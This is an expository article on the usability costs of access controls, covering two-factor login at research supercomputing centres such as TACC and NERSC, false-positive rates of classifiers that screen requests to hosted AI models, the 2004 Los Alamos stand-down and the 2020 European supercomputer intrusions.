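# Usability costs of access controls on research computing and frontier AI systems

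## What access controls are and how their cost to users is counted

An access control is any rule or mechanism that decides who may use a computer, a dataset or an AI model, and for what. Examples include password prompts, firewalls, committees that approve applications for medical records, and programs that screen questions to a chatbot and refuse some of them. Organisations install these controls to prevent theft, damage and misuse, but they also affect legitimate users. An authorised physicist still has to find her phone and type a code to log in, and a biologist with a harmless question may get a refusal because its wording resembles that of a dangerous one.

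Legitimate users are people entitled to do the work that an access control delays, degrades or blocks. The control's usability cost is the time and capability they lose, the work they abandon and the workarounds they use.

### Shared research computers and hosted AI models

Much scientific computing needs machines too large for one laboratory to own. High-performance computing (HPC) means computing on clusters or supercomputers that many research groups share. NIST's *An Action Plan for High Performance Computing Security* (2016), a working draft from the US standards agency, distinguishes login nodes, where users connect and prepare their work, from compute nodes, which do the calculations, and data-storage nodes, which move files in and out. Scientists usually connect from a laptop over the internet, commonly through ssh ("secure shell"). *Cybersecurity Training for Users of Remote Computing*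 (Ponce and van Zon, 2023), which draws on experience training supercomputer users in Toronto, explains that ssh encrypts the traffic between the two computers.

The features that make such a system useful also make it hard to guard. According to NIST, academic users are widely dispersed and often work in international collaborations, so a centre cannot simply cut its machine off from the outside world and can do very little background checking. Users also write their own programs, which gives malicious software a way in. The NIST draft offers a rule of thumb that ease of use trades off directly against security, but this is an impression from practitioners rather than a measured result, and the document is marked as tentative.

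A hosted AI model is a different kind of shared machine. The company that built it keeps the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on servers it controls. Customers send requests through a web page or from their own software, without getting access to the weights. Companies offer many frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) this way. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's permission or knowledge, so the company has to protect them from theft. It also has to guard against paying customers who use ordinary accounts to get help with an attack.

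### Identity, permission and placement

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication and authorization in terms that are still useful. Authentication means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization means granting that person access to certain information. In the paper's model, each protected object is surrounded by a wall with a door, and a guard at the door requires something the visitor possesses to match something the guard knows.

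Authentication checks who a user is, for example with a password, while file permissions determine what that user may do. A student with a valid account passes authentication but still cannot open another group's patient records. Someone who steals the student's password gets the same access as the student, since the system cannot tell them apart. Two-factor login makes stolen passwords harder to use by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to the password or key, but it does not restrict a student whose permissions are too broad.

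Hosted models fit this scheme less well because the same customer may send both harmless and dangerous requests, and neither identity nor file permissions can distinguish them. Companies therefore add a classifier, a smaller automated model that screens requests or answers and can block them. It estimates the user's purpose from the words alone. After a block, the company may refuse outright or use a fallback, passing the request to a less capable model. It may also offer verified access, with looser restrictions for users who have proved their identity and purpose, which makes the decision depend more on who is asking again.

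The placement of a control is the point at which it acts, and it largely settles which users pay.

| Placement | Typical control | What a legitimate user may meet |
|---|---|---|
| Network edge | A firewall that drops unfamiliar connections | A slow transfer, or no connection while travelling |
| Login | Password, key, two-factor login | Extra seconds every time; no entry after losing a phone |
| File | Permissions for reading or changing it | An error on opening a colleague's data |
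| Data exit | An egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave in a given time | A wait before results can go anywhere |
| Model request | A classifier | A refusal, or a weaker answer from a fallback model |
| Whole service | A shutdown or suspension | No work until it ends |

Controls that address the same threat can burden users quite differently. A centre worried about stolen passwords can require a second factor, which slightly inconveniences every user every day. It can also cap outgoing data, which most users will never notice but which may severely disrupt the work of the few who move very large files.

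### From acceptable interfaces to rational refusal

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is also the usual starting point for thinking about the burden on users. One of its eight design principles for protection mechanisms is "psychological acceptability", which means that the interface should be easy enough for people to apply the protection correctly and routinely. It should also match the user's idea of what she is trying to protect, because she will make errors if she has to translate her intention into a very different set of commands. Usability matters here because security depends on it, and hardly at all for the sake of the user's convenience.

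Some of the other principles can make systems harder to use. "Complete mediation" requires a check on every access to every object, and each check may cause a delay. Under "fail-safe defaults", the system grants access only where someone has given permission, so a mistake tends to result in a refusal. Saltzer and Schroeder call this safe because people will quickly detect the mistake. The person who detects it is usually a legitimate user who cannot get in. A classifier that looks for bad requests and allows the rest takes the opposite approach, and they warn that such mechanisms tend to fail by allowing access, possibly without anyone noticing. They also saw that withdrawing permission while someone is working is difficult, because letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, while cutting her off at once may severely disrupt her work.

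Adams and Sasse, in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), asked employees why they broke password rules. They gathered 139 questionnaire responses, about half from a single technology company, and held 30 interviews there and at a construction firm. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down in some form. Employees said they had more passwords than they could remember and that forced monthly changes made this worse, so they kept notes, chose easy words or reused one name with a new number each time. The monthly changes were meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, but they had made passwords easier to steal. Adams and Sasse put much of the blame on security departments that told users little about real threats and knew little about their work. The evidence is self-reported and comes from a small number of workplaces, but the paper changed the question from what is wrong with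 users to what the mechanism requires of them.

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large commercial organisations. It concludes that people weigh the costs and benefits of compliance to themselves, along with those they perceive for the organisation, and that they comply with security measures up to a point, after which compliance wanes. It proposes that managers treat this willingness to comply like a financial budget and spend it where compliance matters most. A set of slides on the same work, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, adds that perceived cost matters more than measurable cost and that the load accumulates over tasks. An extra login code may therefore be tolerable in one workplace but too much in another where staff already struggle with encrypted drives and forced updates. The 17 interviews do not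 establish where the threshold lies, so the budget is better treated as a way of thinking about compliance than as a measured quantity.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore security advice are often right to do so. If an attack does harm H to each victim, and a piece of advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, the advice is worth following only if the effort it takes each year is less than Δp × H. For example, an attack that hits 1% of users a year and wastes ten hours of each victim's time takes an average of six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

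Few of the measures Herley examined come close to saving users as much time as they take. He estimated that 0.37% of users fall for phishing (fake messages and sites that collect passwords) each year. If each victim loses ten hours, the expected loss is 2.22 minutes per user per year. Spending a minute a day inspecting web addresses would take each user 365 minutes a year, about 164 times that loss. Herley thinks security specialists overlook this because they weigh advice against the worst-case harm instead of the average harm, and because they treat users' time as worth nothing. He valued one hour of time from all 180 million American adults online at $2.6 billion.

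Herley grants that strong passwords are better than weak ones, and his paper ends by saying that it does not encourage ignoring security policies. He also concedes that nobody knows how often most attacks succeed, which weakens any confident claim that the advice is or isn't worth users' effort. Unlike Adams and Sasse, who wanted users to be better informed, he wanted the security profession to be better informed.

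The main reply to Herley is that on a shared system, one user's lapse can harm everyone else. His typical victim loses her own time, and perhaps some money that the bank will refund. Ponce and van Zon explain that a thief with an ordinary user's account can normally reach only that user's files and whatever others have shared with her, but a flaw in the system's software may let him gain an administrator's powers. An out-of-date laptop can also lead to the compromise of the remote machine it connects to. Liu, Wang and Camp, in *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, use the term "inadvertent insiders" for trusted users who mean no harm but whose carelessness gives an outsider their privileges. The paper describes this danger as being as old as the trick of turning a weak user password into full control of a machine.

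This keeps Herley's inequality but changes what H includes. A user who counts only her own losses may still be right that the second factor isn't worth the effort, but the centre has to count the losses of all its users and may be right to require it. That is a reason to build the second factor into the login instead of only recommending it. The strength of this reply depends on how often a single stolen account gives an attacker control of the whole machine, which will differ a good deal between a well-maintained cluster and a neglected one.

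### The accounting

The comparison needs two lines:

*Yearly cost = users × uses per user × time per use + blocked work*

*Yearly benefit = reduction in the yearly chance of an incident × loss per incident*

A hypothetical computing centre has 5,000 users, who each log in three times a day on 220 days a year. Two-factor login adds 20 seconds to each of these 3.3 million logins, which comes to 66 million seconds, or about 18,300 hours a year. A serious break-in would shut down the machine for ten working days, and each user would lose four hours of work a day, or 200,000 hours in total. (All these figures are invented, and measurements from real centres could change any of them.) Dividing 18,300 by 200,000 gives about 9%, so the control saves as much time as it takes up if it lowers the yearly chance of such a break-in by about 9 percentage points, say from 12% to 3%.

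Each user here spends a minute per working day on the second factor. Herley's users would spend the same time reading web addresses, and he found that absurdly wasteful. The two cases differ almost entirely in how many people a break-in harms. If each break-in took 40 hours from only the careless account holder, the second factor would have to prevent break-ins to about 460 of the 5,000 users' accounts every year to break even. Because the hypothetical incident takes 40 hours from all 5,000 users, preventing one about every eleven years is enough.

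Blocked work can easily take more time from users than the seconds spent logging in. Many researchers run unattended programs that log in at night to fetch data, and these programs can't get a code from a phone. Suppose the new login breaks these programs for one user in ten, and each affected user spends 20 hours rebuilding them. That adds 10,000 hours in the first year and raises the break-even point to about 14 percentage points. An average over all 5,000 users would hide that 500 of them lost several times as many hours as the others. Asking for the code only once a day, however, would cut the time spent on logins by two-thirds.

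The reduction in risk is the least reliable number in the calculation. Serious incidents are rare, and a centre that has had none since it tightened its logins cannot tell whether the control or luck was responsible. The reduction also depends on how much the control burdens users. If Adams and Sasse were right, a sufficiently irritating control drives people to shared accounts and other shortcuts, which removes some of the expected protection.

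A count of lost hours leaves out stolen data, abandoned projects and harm to third parties. Patient records stay stolen after the cluster is running again. Abandoned projects are harder to notice, because a researcher who gives up on an application for data produces no delayed logins or complaints. Omitting them understates the cost of access controls. If intruders use the centre's machines to attack a hospital, preventing the hospital's losses should count as a benefit of any control that would have stopped the attack.

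For hosted AI models, most of the benefit of access controls may be preventing harm to third parties, since the victim of an attack planned with a model's help is usually not a customer of the company. A cluster user who enters an authentication code gets some protection in return, but a customer whose harmless question is refused gets almost nothing. Herley's reasoning implies that she will look for a way around the refusal.

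### Rare threats and false alarms

A login check treats every user alike. Classifiers and other controls that try to pick out the few dangerous users or requests have the added problem of false positives, which are harmless users or requests treated as threats. The number of false positives depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all requests that are malicious.

Suppose a company receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter stops 99% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones. (These rates are invented too.) It therefore stops 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the stopped requests is malicious, even though the filter classifies 99% of each kind correctly.

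The share of harmless requests that the filter stops is easy to confuse with the share of stopped requests that are harmless. The company can truthfully report that the first is only 1%, and a critic can truthfully report that the second is 99%. Reducing false alarms would help far more than improving detection. Even a filter that caught every malicious request would stop only one more than it does now. If it wrongly stopped 0.1% of harmless requests instead of 1%, about one in eleven stopped requests would be malicious.

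Herley describes a real case near the extreme, the warnings that web browsers show when a site's security certificate, the file used to verify its identity, is invalid or out of date. As far as he could determine, practically 100% of these warnings were false positives. Attackers had adapted by almost never using certificates on fake sites, and the few who did used valid ones, so the warnings came from honest sites with careless administrators. He cites Sunshine and colleagues, who found that repeated warnings without any real threat in effect train people to ignore them.

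A filter can be worth using even if few of its alarms are genuine. If each of the 9,999 wrongly stopped requests delayed its sender by ten minutes, the total delay would be about 1,700 hours. A company might well accept that delay to stop 99 attempts at something catastrophic, but it would not be worth it to stop 99 attempts at a rude joke.

The distribution of false positives also matters. If they are spread evenly, a 1% rate means that someone who sends a hundred harmless requests will see one refusal, which is a nuisance. But filters flag requests that resemble dangerous ones, and some legitimate research does. NIST gives the example of a supercomputer simulation of hot plasma, which could be indistinguishable from a model of a nuclear detonation. If all 9,999 false positives in the invented case fell on one research field that sent 20,000 of the million requests, that field would have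 about half of its requests refused, and the overall rate would still be 1%.

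## Two-factor login at supercomputing centres

The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), at the University of Texas at Austin, runs supercomputers for academic researchers. *HPC Current Use and Practice* (West, 2016), a talk by the centre's director of strategic initiatives, describes more than 10,000 TACC users in 2016. They were citizens of scores of countries, and none had gone through a background check, according to the talk. By then TACC required two-factor login on all its systems.

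### Stolen passwords and keys

If a centre requires only a password, an intruder who has a scientist's password can log in as that scientist. In slides on its security practice, TACC (2016) assumed that about 5% of user accounts are usually compromised because of things their owners have done elsewhere. The figure is a planning assumption, not a count, but a centre that accepts it has little reason to rely on passwords alone.

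Many scientists log in with SSH keys instead. The user's computer generates two files, a private key that stays there and a public key that goes to the supercomputer. As Ponce and van Zon explain, the supercomputer encrypts a challenge with the public key, and only a computer holding the private key can decrypt it and send back the right answer. The private key never crosses the network, so nobody can intercept it there. But anyone who copies the private key file can log in if its owner has not protected it with a passphrase.

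The Swedish supercomputer centre NSC warns that an intruder who reaches one user's files will typically go on to seek administrator privileges. Adamson's *HPC Cybersecurity Best Practices*, a guide for users of the supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, describes an attack that begins with a login stolen at another facility and ends with the intruder collecting other users' logins. Break-ins can spread from centre to centre this way. Hazlewood, Kovatch and colleagues, in *Improved grid security posture through multi-factor authentication*, cite an incident in 2004 and 2005 on TeraGrid, a network of American research computers, to show how far an attacker can get with reusable passwords.

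### TACC's rollout

TACC first hoped for a second factor that users would barely notice. In 2013 it announced a trial of Toopher, which relied on smartphones and GPS. Jay Boisseau, its director at the time, said in insideHPC's *TACC to Test Pilot Toopher Authentication Technology* (2013) that he wanted to maximise security "while not imposing barriers to using the systems". Another company then bought Toopher, and TACC backed out of the partnership. It considered products from Duo, RSA, Gemalto and Yubikey but found them all too expensive.

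The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) built its own system around LinOTP, an open-source program for checking one-time codes, and wrote its own phone apps. According to TACC, users could get codes free from an app or by text message, or pay a modest fee for a small device that produces them. Administrators still needed RSA's commercial tokens for the most powerful accounts. *Securing HPC* (2017), the centre's paper on the project, describes a phased deployment across systems with more than 10,000 accounts, using components that other centres can download free.

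Before the change, a user logged in by typing a command containing her username and the machine's address, then her password. With a key, she did not need the password. The present login, as TACC (2025) describes it, also requires a six-digit code after the password or key. A user with an app copies the code from it. The app calculates the code from the current time and a secret it shares with the server. If she mistypes the code, she waits up to a minute for the next one. A user who has chosen text messages may also wait up to a minute for the code to arrive.

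Users outside the United States have to use an app, because TACC found international text messages too expensive. Someone who loses her phone can unpair it from her account by email and pair a new one. This is convenient, but it makes the second factor depend partly on the security of her email. The 2025 instructions offer only text messages and standard authenticator apps, so the paid devices are no longer an option.

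The centre's published totals give little indication of how much two-factor login burdened its users. West reported that in the year to September 2016, 5,303 people ran about 1.76 million jobs on Stampede, one of TACC's machines, and staff resolved 4,720 support tickets. The ticket total covers every kind of problem, with no separate figure for login trouble.

West thought that once a system has basic protections, such as a password on the administrator's account, further security is "a direct and unavoidable drag on user productivity". He also thought that agencies which try to eliminate risk instead of managing it waste millions of dollars on each of the largest machines, though his slides contain no calculation. Even so, he included two-factor login among the measures TACC thought reasonable. He dismissed 15-character passwords that change every 30 days as "security theater".

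SciNet, the Toronto centre, published better figures for a related change, the move from passwords to SSH keys on its Niagara cluster. Ponce and van Zon give the weekly share of users with keys. It was 38% in the week ending 10 October 2021, 59% four weeks later and 86% by 12 December. It fell to 78% in early January, then reached 89% in the week before SciNet disabled passwords on 22 January 2022. The centre ran drop-in sessions for people who needed help, and restricted password logins during "brownouts" to encourage users to switch. Ponce and van Zon call the adoption smooth. Their final figure of 100% was almost inevitable once passwords had stopped working, and it would not include users who gave up on the cluster.

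### Programs that log in by themselves

Two-factor login is a greater burden on research computing than on office work, largely because research relies on unattended programs, which cannot supply a code. These include scripts that fetch data, software that sends measurements from laboratory instruments to the cluster, and science gateways. A science gateway is a website that submits jobs for all its visitors, so they can use a supercomputer without logging in to it directly.

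Two-factor login doesn't affect jobs already in the queue. In the workflow Adamson describes, the user enters the second factor once, at the login node, and other programs then assign the job to compute nodes and schedule the transfer of its results without requiring it again. The difficulty arises when the program directing the work runs outside the supercomputer. Adamson notes that more than 300 systems exist for automating scientific work, and that those directing a supercomputer from outside usually have to store credentials. Two-factor login is meant to make stored credentials insufficient, so it blocks legitimate programs as well as attackers.

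ATLAS and CMS, two large particle-physics experiments at CERN, would ideally submit jobs to computing centres entirely automatically after the initial setup. The *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023) says that two-factor login works well for individuals and small groups who submit jobs by hand, but calls automation "extremely difficult" where a centre requires a human step. An experiment may then be unable to use the machine at all.

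Even manual file transfers can trigger repeated two-factor requests. For the University of Florida's cluster, UF Research Computing advises users of the file-transfer program Cyberduck to change a setting so that they approve one request per session instead of one per file.

### Exemptions

Some centres have solved the physicists' problem by accepting an SSH key without a code if the connection comes from one of a few approved servers. They treat the server's address as the second factor. A thief who has only copied the key cannot use it from his own computer, but if he breaks into an approved server, he has both the key and the right address.

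An exemption can also cover everything inside a centre's own network. At the University of Maryland's computing institute, UMIACS, users who have logged in once with a second factor can reach other machines on the network without giving it again. This is a sensible convenience, but it also lets an intruder who reaches one machine move to others without a second factor.

According to UT Austin's *About TACC Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)*, TACC exempts Globus and iRODS, two systems for moving and managing research data, from the second factor. Automated programs can use project or community accounts. Researchers can also have a program already running at TACC fetch the data, so that no outside machine has to log in.

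Under the first exemption, a stolen password may still be enough to reach someone's files. Shared accounts make it harder to tell who did what, while Oak Ridge requires an identifiable person to be responsible for every action on its machines. Adamson concedes that Globus in some sense breaks Oak Ridge's ban on delegating credentials. The laboratory allows Globus anyway and compensates with certificates that expire sooner.

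A centre may instead require a second factor only for work with sensitive data. In October 2016 the University of Utah's centre, CHPC (2016), required one for its protected environment and was preparing to require one from groups working with human genomic data, but not for its other computers. This spares most researchers the extra login step but leaves their accounts open to anyone with a stolen password.

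### Short-lived keys

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), at Berkeley Lab in California, looked for a way to keep the second factor and still let scripts run. NERSC (2019) announced that it would require two-factor login from that January. Until then, its users had made their own SSH keys, which never expired. NERSC's *Using sshproxy* describes the replacement, in which the user runs a small program called sshproxy and types her password followed by a one-time code. The service then creates a new pair of keys and a certificate, a signed file stating when the key expires, and her computer downloads them. The login machine checks the certificate's signature and expiry date, so she and her scripts can connect with that key for the next 24 hours without another code.

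A stolen key therefore stops working within a day, whereas an old key might have worked for years. Until it expires, a thief can log in with the key alone. Malware that remains on the user's laptop can also steal the next day's key. For automated work that has to run longer, NERSC (2018) offered longer-lived keys to users who could justify them, which gives a thief more time to use a stolen copy.

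*Multi Factor Authentification*, a guide from the Swiss national supercomputing centre (CSCS), describes a similar scheme. Users can no longer connect with keys they made themselves. Instead, the centre issues each user at most five certified keys a day, each valid for 24 hours.

Entering a code even once a day is impractical for some programs and users. A NERSC client called sshproxy-rust stores both the password and the secret that generates the codes on the user's computer, so that it can request a new key without a phone. Anyone who controls that computer then controls both factors. NERSC itself listed a desktop app as one alternative to a phone app. Such an app generates the codes on the same computer where the user types the password.

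NERSC's staff considered their deployment a success. In *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure*, they judged that the harder problems had been largely social, and they credited sshproxy with reducing the burden on users and staff. They were assessing their own project, but their claim about users is plausible because sshproxy requires one code a day instead of one at every login.

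### Web portals and university accounts

A web portal can spare users a separate login. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a description of a British supercomputer for AI research, sets out a plan for users to sign in through a website with their university accounts and whatever second factor the university already uses. The same sign-in produces a certificate for SSH. Many AI researchers have worked only with web-based services, and the designers wanted the supercomputer to feel familiar to them.

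Prout, Arcand and colleagues argue in *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication* (2019) that this arrangement also improves security. People use their university account more often than their supercomputer account, so they are more likely to notice if someone has taken it over, and the university is more likely to act when they leave. However, the supercomputing centre gives up some control, because it has to trust each university's checks, and a stolen university account may also give access to the supercomputer.

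Berkeley Lab asked users for a NERSC code whenever their home institution did not confirm that it had used a second factor. This sometimes made more work for users. *The LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (2022) acknowledges that the new software did not limit how often users were asked for a code, although they were used to one request a day.

### Measuring the time lost

NIST has studied how logging in affects office workers. *Authentication Diary Study* (Steves, Chisnell and colleagues, 2014) examined how authentication interferes with the work it is supposed to enable, and how people add up the burden over a day. *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014) describes the method, which was to ask 23 employees of a US government organisation to record every authentication in a 24-hour period.

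Diaries are good at catching interruptions that login records miss, such as a minute spent looking for a phone. But 23 people in one organisation are too few to give a reliable average for anyone else. Diaries can also miss failures in automated work, because nobody is there to record them. If a cluster rejects a script overnight, its owner may record only a single login the next day, when she finds that her data never arrived.

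Failed attempts add to the time users spend logging in. *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life*, which used wearable digital diaries, found that systems wrongly rejected 3% to 12% of attempts across many types of authentication. If those rates held on a cluster, a user who logged in three times a day on 220 days a year would face 20 to 79 wrongful rejections. Logging in once a day would reduce that to 7 to 26.

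Universities that timed two-factor login on their ordinary web services found that it takes each user tens of minutes a year. Cluster users can easily lose more, because SSH often requires the second factor at every login, whereas a website can skip it on a browser it recognises. In the worst case at TACC, someone who logged in three times a day and waited a full minute for each text message would lose 11 hours over 220 days. An app would be much quicker. Prapty and Tsudik (2026) complained in *DuoLungo*, their usability study of the Duo two-factor system, that nobody had investigated its usability thoroughly or recently, even though thousands of organisations depend on it.

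### Codes and phishing-resistant keys

Two-factor login spread further after intruders with stolen credentials forced several European supercomputers offline in 2020. *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* (2020) lists two core problems behind that attack, the absence of strong authentication and careless handling of SSH keys. The University of Cambridge has required a second factor since November 2022 (*MultiFactor Authentication (MFA)*), and the Leibniz computing centre (LRZ) near Munich has done so since July 2023 (*Two-Factor Authentication on the Linux Cluster*). Both centres kept the existing passwords and keys and added the second factor to them.

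Six-digit codes remain standard at TACC and in NERSC's current user instructions, *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)*. They protect well against a previously stolen password but less well against a fake login page that asks for both the password and the code, because the attacker can enter both on the real site before the code expires. Phishing-resistant keys prevent this attack by signing a challenge tied to the genuine site's address, so a response given to a fake site doesn't work anywhere else.

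Many YubiKeys, small devices that plug into a computer, can resist phishing, but only if they are set up to do so. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Multifactor authentication*, a guide for users of the country's national research computers, tells users to set the device up to type a 32-character one-time code when they touch its button. This saves them from copying digits off a phone, but a fake login page could capture the code just as it could capture a six-digit one.

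## Whole-facility shutdowns: Los Alamos in 2004 and European supercomputers in 2020

Shutting down a whole facility is the most drastic access control, because it keeps out every legitimate user along with any intruder. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, stopped almost all its work in July 2004 after two classified computer disks seemed to have gone missing. The disks turned out never to have existed. In May 2020, supercomputing centres in several European countries cut off their users after intruders logged in with stolen SSH credentials. The intrusions spread between centres through researchers who had accounts at more than one.

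### Ten months at Los Alamos

After staff reported the disks missing on 7 July 2004, the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, at first ordered only a search and a partial stand-down in weapons physics. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), employees who had had access to the disks needed an escort to enter the area.

The stoppage then grew quickly, according to *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. On 14 July a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing the required eye protection. The next day Nanos stopped all work with classified removable media, such as disks and portable hard drives. On 16 July he suspended everything except activities designated as critical. Laboratory officials told GAO that in both incidents employees had ignored procedures and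 then tried to cover up what had happened.

Over the following days, managers and federal officials sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level, with the safest restarting first.

| Risk | Activities | Examples | Cleared to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | 75% by 31 July 2004; all by 18 August |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | 83% by 25 October; all by 16 December |
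| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified removable media | 47% by 16 December; 78% by 3 February 2005; all by 27 May |

Before low-risk work could resume, supervisors had to meet each employee individually to confirm their commitment to the rules. Riskier work needed a self-assessment, a review by senior managers, and approval from both the director and the federal site manager. The stand-down officially ended on 27 May 2005, more than ten months after it began.

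By mid-August 2004, reports citing an FBI investigation claimed that the disks had never existed, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, reached the same conclusion in a report the following January. Employees had entered inventory numbers for two disks that nobody created, and they later falsified the records to hide the mistake.

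### Delays and two cost estimates

Nuclear weapons programmes suffered most, because they relied on the hazardous facilities that reopened last. The project to refurbish the W76, a Navy warhead, completed its final design review three months late. Repairs to a facility that takes X-ray images of mock weapons as they implode fell six months behind. Managers told GAO that almost all programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005. The programmes caught up partly by dropping less important tests and allowing less time to analyse the others, which would have made a bad test result harder to deal with.

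The laboratory's supercomputers kept running during the shutdown, and scientists at other laboratories could still use them, but Los Alamos's own scientists could not do any classified computing for two months. The simulation programme missed three of its 13 milestones for the year, and its staff worked overtime to make up the lost time.

The Los Alamos shutdown also disrupted work elsewhere. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, could not build 300 neutron generators because Los Alamos could not supply a part. Every nuclear weapon needs these generators, and they wear out. Some international nuclear inspectors went into the field without training they should have received at Los Alamos. Researchers who had travelled there to use its high-strength magnets had to fly home. Exemptions prevented some larger losses. Officials allowed one shipment of test nuclear fuel to France because they expected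 a delay to set the project back several years and add $1 billion to its cost.

Los Alamos estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratory for the Energy Department, put the cost at up to $370 million. The laboratory's operating costs were about $2 billion a year, so the estimates range from about 6% to about 19% of a year's spending.

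The gap comes mostly from how each side counted people who had returned to some of their work. GAO illustrates this with a hypothetical unit whose labour costs $10,000 a day and which spends 40% of its time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work. Once the low-risk work had resumed, the laboratory would count $6,000 a day as the cost of the stand-down. Once the moderate-risk work had resumed too, it would count $1,000 a day. NNSA would count the full $10,000 a day until all the work had resumed.

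NNSA also included management and other support costs that the laboratory had mostly left out. Adding these to the laboratory's estimate would raise it only to about $155 million, so the all-or-nothing rule explains most of the difference. NNSA accepted that its figure was too high. It used the rule because the laboratory had not recorded how employees spent their time, and nobody could check the managers' estimates afterwards. The laboratory said reconstructing the records from October 2004 would take more than 16,000 staff hours and cost $1.6 million.

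Even accurate timesheets would have left some of the cost uncertain. Scientists who could not run experiments wrote papers and worked through a backlog of safer projects, so their wages were not entirely wasted. But neither estimate specifically counts later delays or the cost of fixing the 3,047 less urgent problems that the reviews found. GAO recommended that contractors set up separate accounting codes to track any future stand-down.

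### The defence of the stand-down

The missing disks did reveal a serious weakness, because an inventory that lists disks nobody made cannot reliably show whether someone has taken a real one. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the Energy Department found no loss of secret weapons data but described the laboratory's cultural weaknesses as severe. The department cut the University of California's fee for running the laboratory by about two-thirds, to $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million, according to CBS News.

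Los Alamos held more than 80,000 pieces of classified removable media before it began reducing the number in late 2003. During the stand-down it destroyed about 15,000 of the remaining 35,000 and moved the rest into 20 central libraries run by security specialists. This was an improvement because far fewer people were now responsible for far fewer disks.

The safety case for the stand-down was broader. GAO lists 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, compared with 81 in fiscal year 2002. The reviews found 430 problems that staff had to fix before restarting and 3,047 that could wait. The federal site manager called the stand-down appropriate, but he had agreed to it at the time, so he was partly judging his own decision.

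It is less clear that the stoppage changed how people behaved. In March 2005, several employees removed their protective equipment in a contaminated area and were exposed to airborne radioactive material. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reports that a contract employee unlawfully took classified information out of the laboratory in 2006. A few incidents cannot show whether the overall rate fell. But laboratory officials had blamed a long-standing belief among staff that the precautions were cumbersome and unnecessary, and a ten-month stoppage that began over two disks that never existed may well have strengthened that belief.

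### Stolen keys across Europe

The first public sign of the European attacks came from ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, where operators disabled logins on 11 May 2020. According to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Hits ARCHER Supercomputer in UK* (2020), running and queued jobs could continue at first, but nobody could submit new ones. The service returned on 21 May.

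Other centres closed within days. Five clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg became unavailable, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*. The research centre at Jülich shut down three systems and the technical university in Dresden shut down one, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*. There were also incidents in Switzerland. By the end of the month, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, had counted nearly a dozen affected supercomputers and data centres (*European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking*, 2020).

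The attackers moved between centres by using researchers' own connections. Davenport (2026), who led the response at the University of Bath, explains how in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*. Bath's cluster, Balena, had about 400 users. Researchers often have accounts on several supercomputers, and SSH keeps a file listing the machines each user has connected to. A second file may record the username and key for each one. An intruder who gets into a researcher's account can therefore find out which other machines the researcher uses and how they log in. If the researcher has also left a private key there without a passphrase, the intruder can use it to log in to those machines.

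At some centres the intruders also gained administrator powers. An email received at Bath on 13 May identified two files they had left behind. One gave them an administrator's command line, and the other was probably a toolkit for altering the logs of who had done what. Davenport says that the academic centres still do not know which flaw the intruders exploited.

Their purpose is also uncertain. The security team at EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, linked two incidents to a group using academic machines to mine cryptocurrency, and described an attacker "hopping from one victim to another", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. In a statement quoted in The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020), the University of Edinburgh denied that the ARCHER incident involved mining and said it had found no evidence of any effect on research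 or personal data. Davenport suspects that the mining may have been camouflage.

### Lost research and new logins

The closures came early in the pandemic, and many of the affected systems were running work on COVID-19, according to DatacenterDynamics. ARCHER was used for coronavirus research, and The Independent's *Supercomputer researching coronavirus taken offline after ‘security incident’* warned of knock-on delays for ARCHER's users.

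The amount of research lost is hard to work out. ARCHER had 118,080 processor cores, so ten idle days would have wasted about 28 million core-hours, but the true loss was smaller because existing jobs continued for a while. *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020) gives the machine's utilisation as 83% in April, 80% in May and 82% in June. If ARCHER had been idle for a third of May, it could not have reached 80% unless its operators left the outage out of the calculation. Utilisation also does not measure how long researchers waited to submit new work or retrieve their results.

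To regain access, every ARCHER user had to reset their password and upload a new SSH key. Self-service requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May and 1,633 in June, about 3,700 more over the two months than at April's rate. Most probably took a few minutes each, so users would have lost far less time to them than to the outage.

ARCHER's users now needed both a password and an SSH key with a passphrase, whereas a stolen key alone might previously have been enough to log in. The centre could enforce the password but not the passphrase because, as Davenport points out, a supercomputer's administrators cannot tell whether a user has protected the private key on her own computer. An intruder who controls a login machine may also be able to record passwords as users type them.

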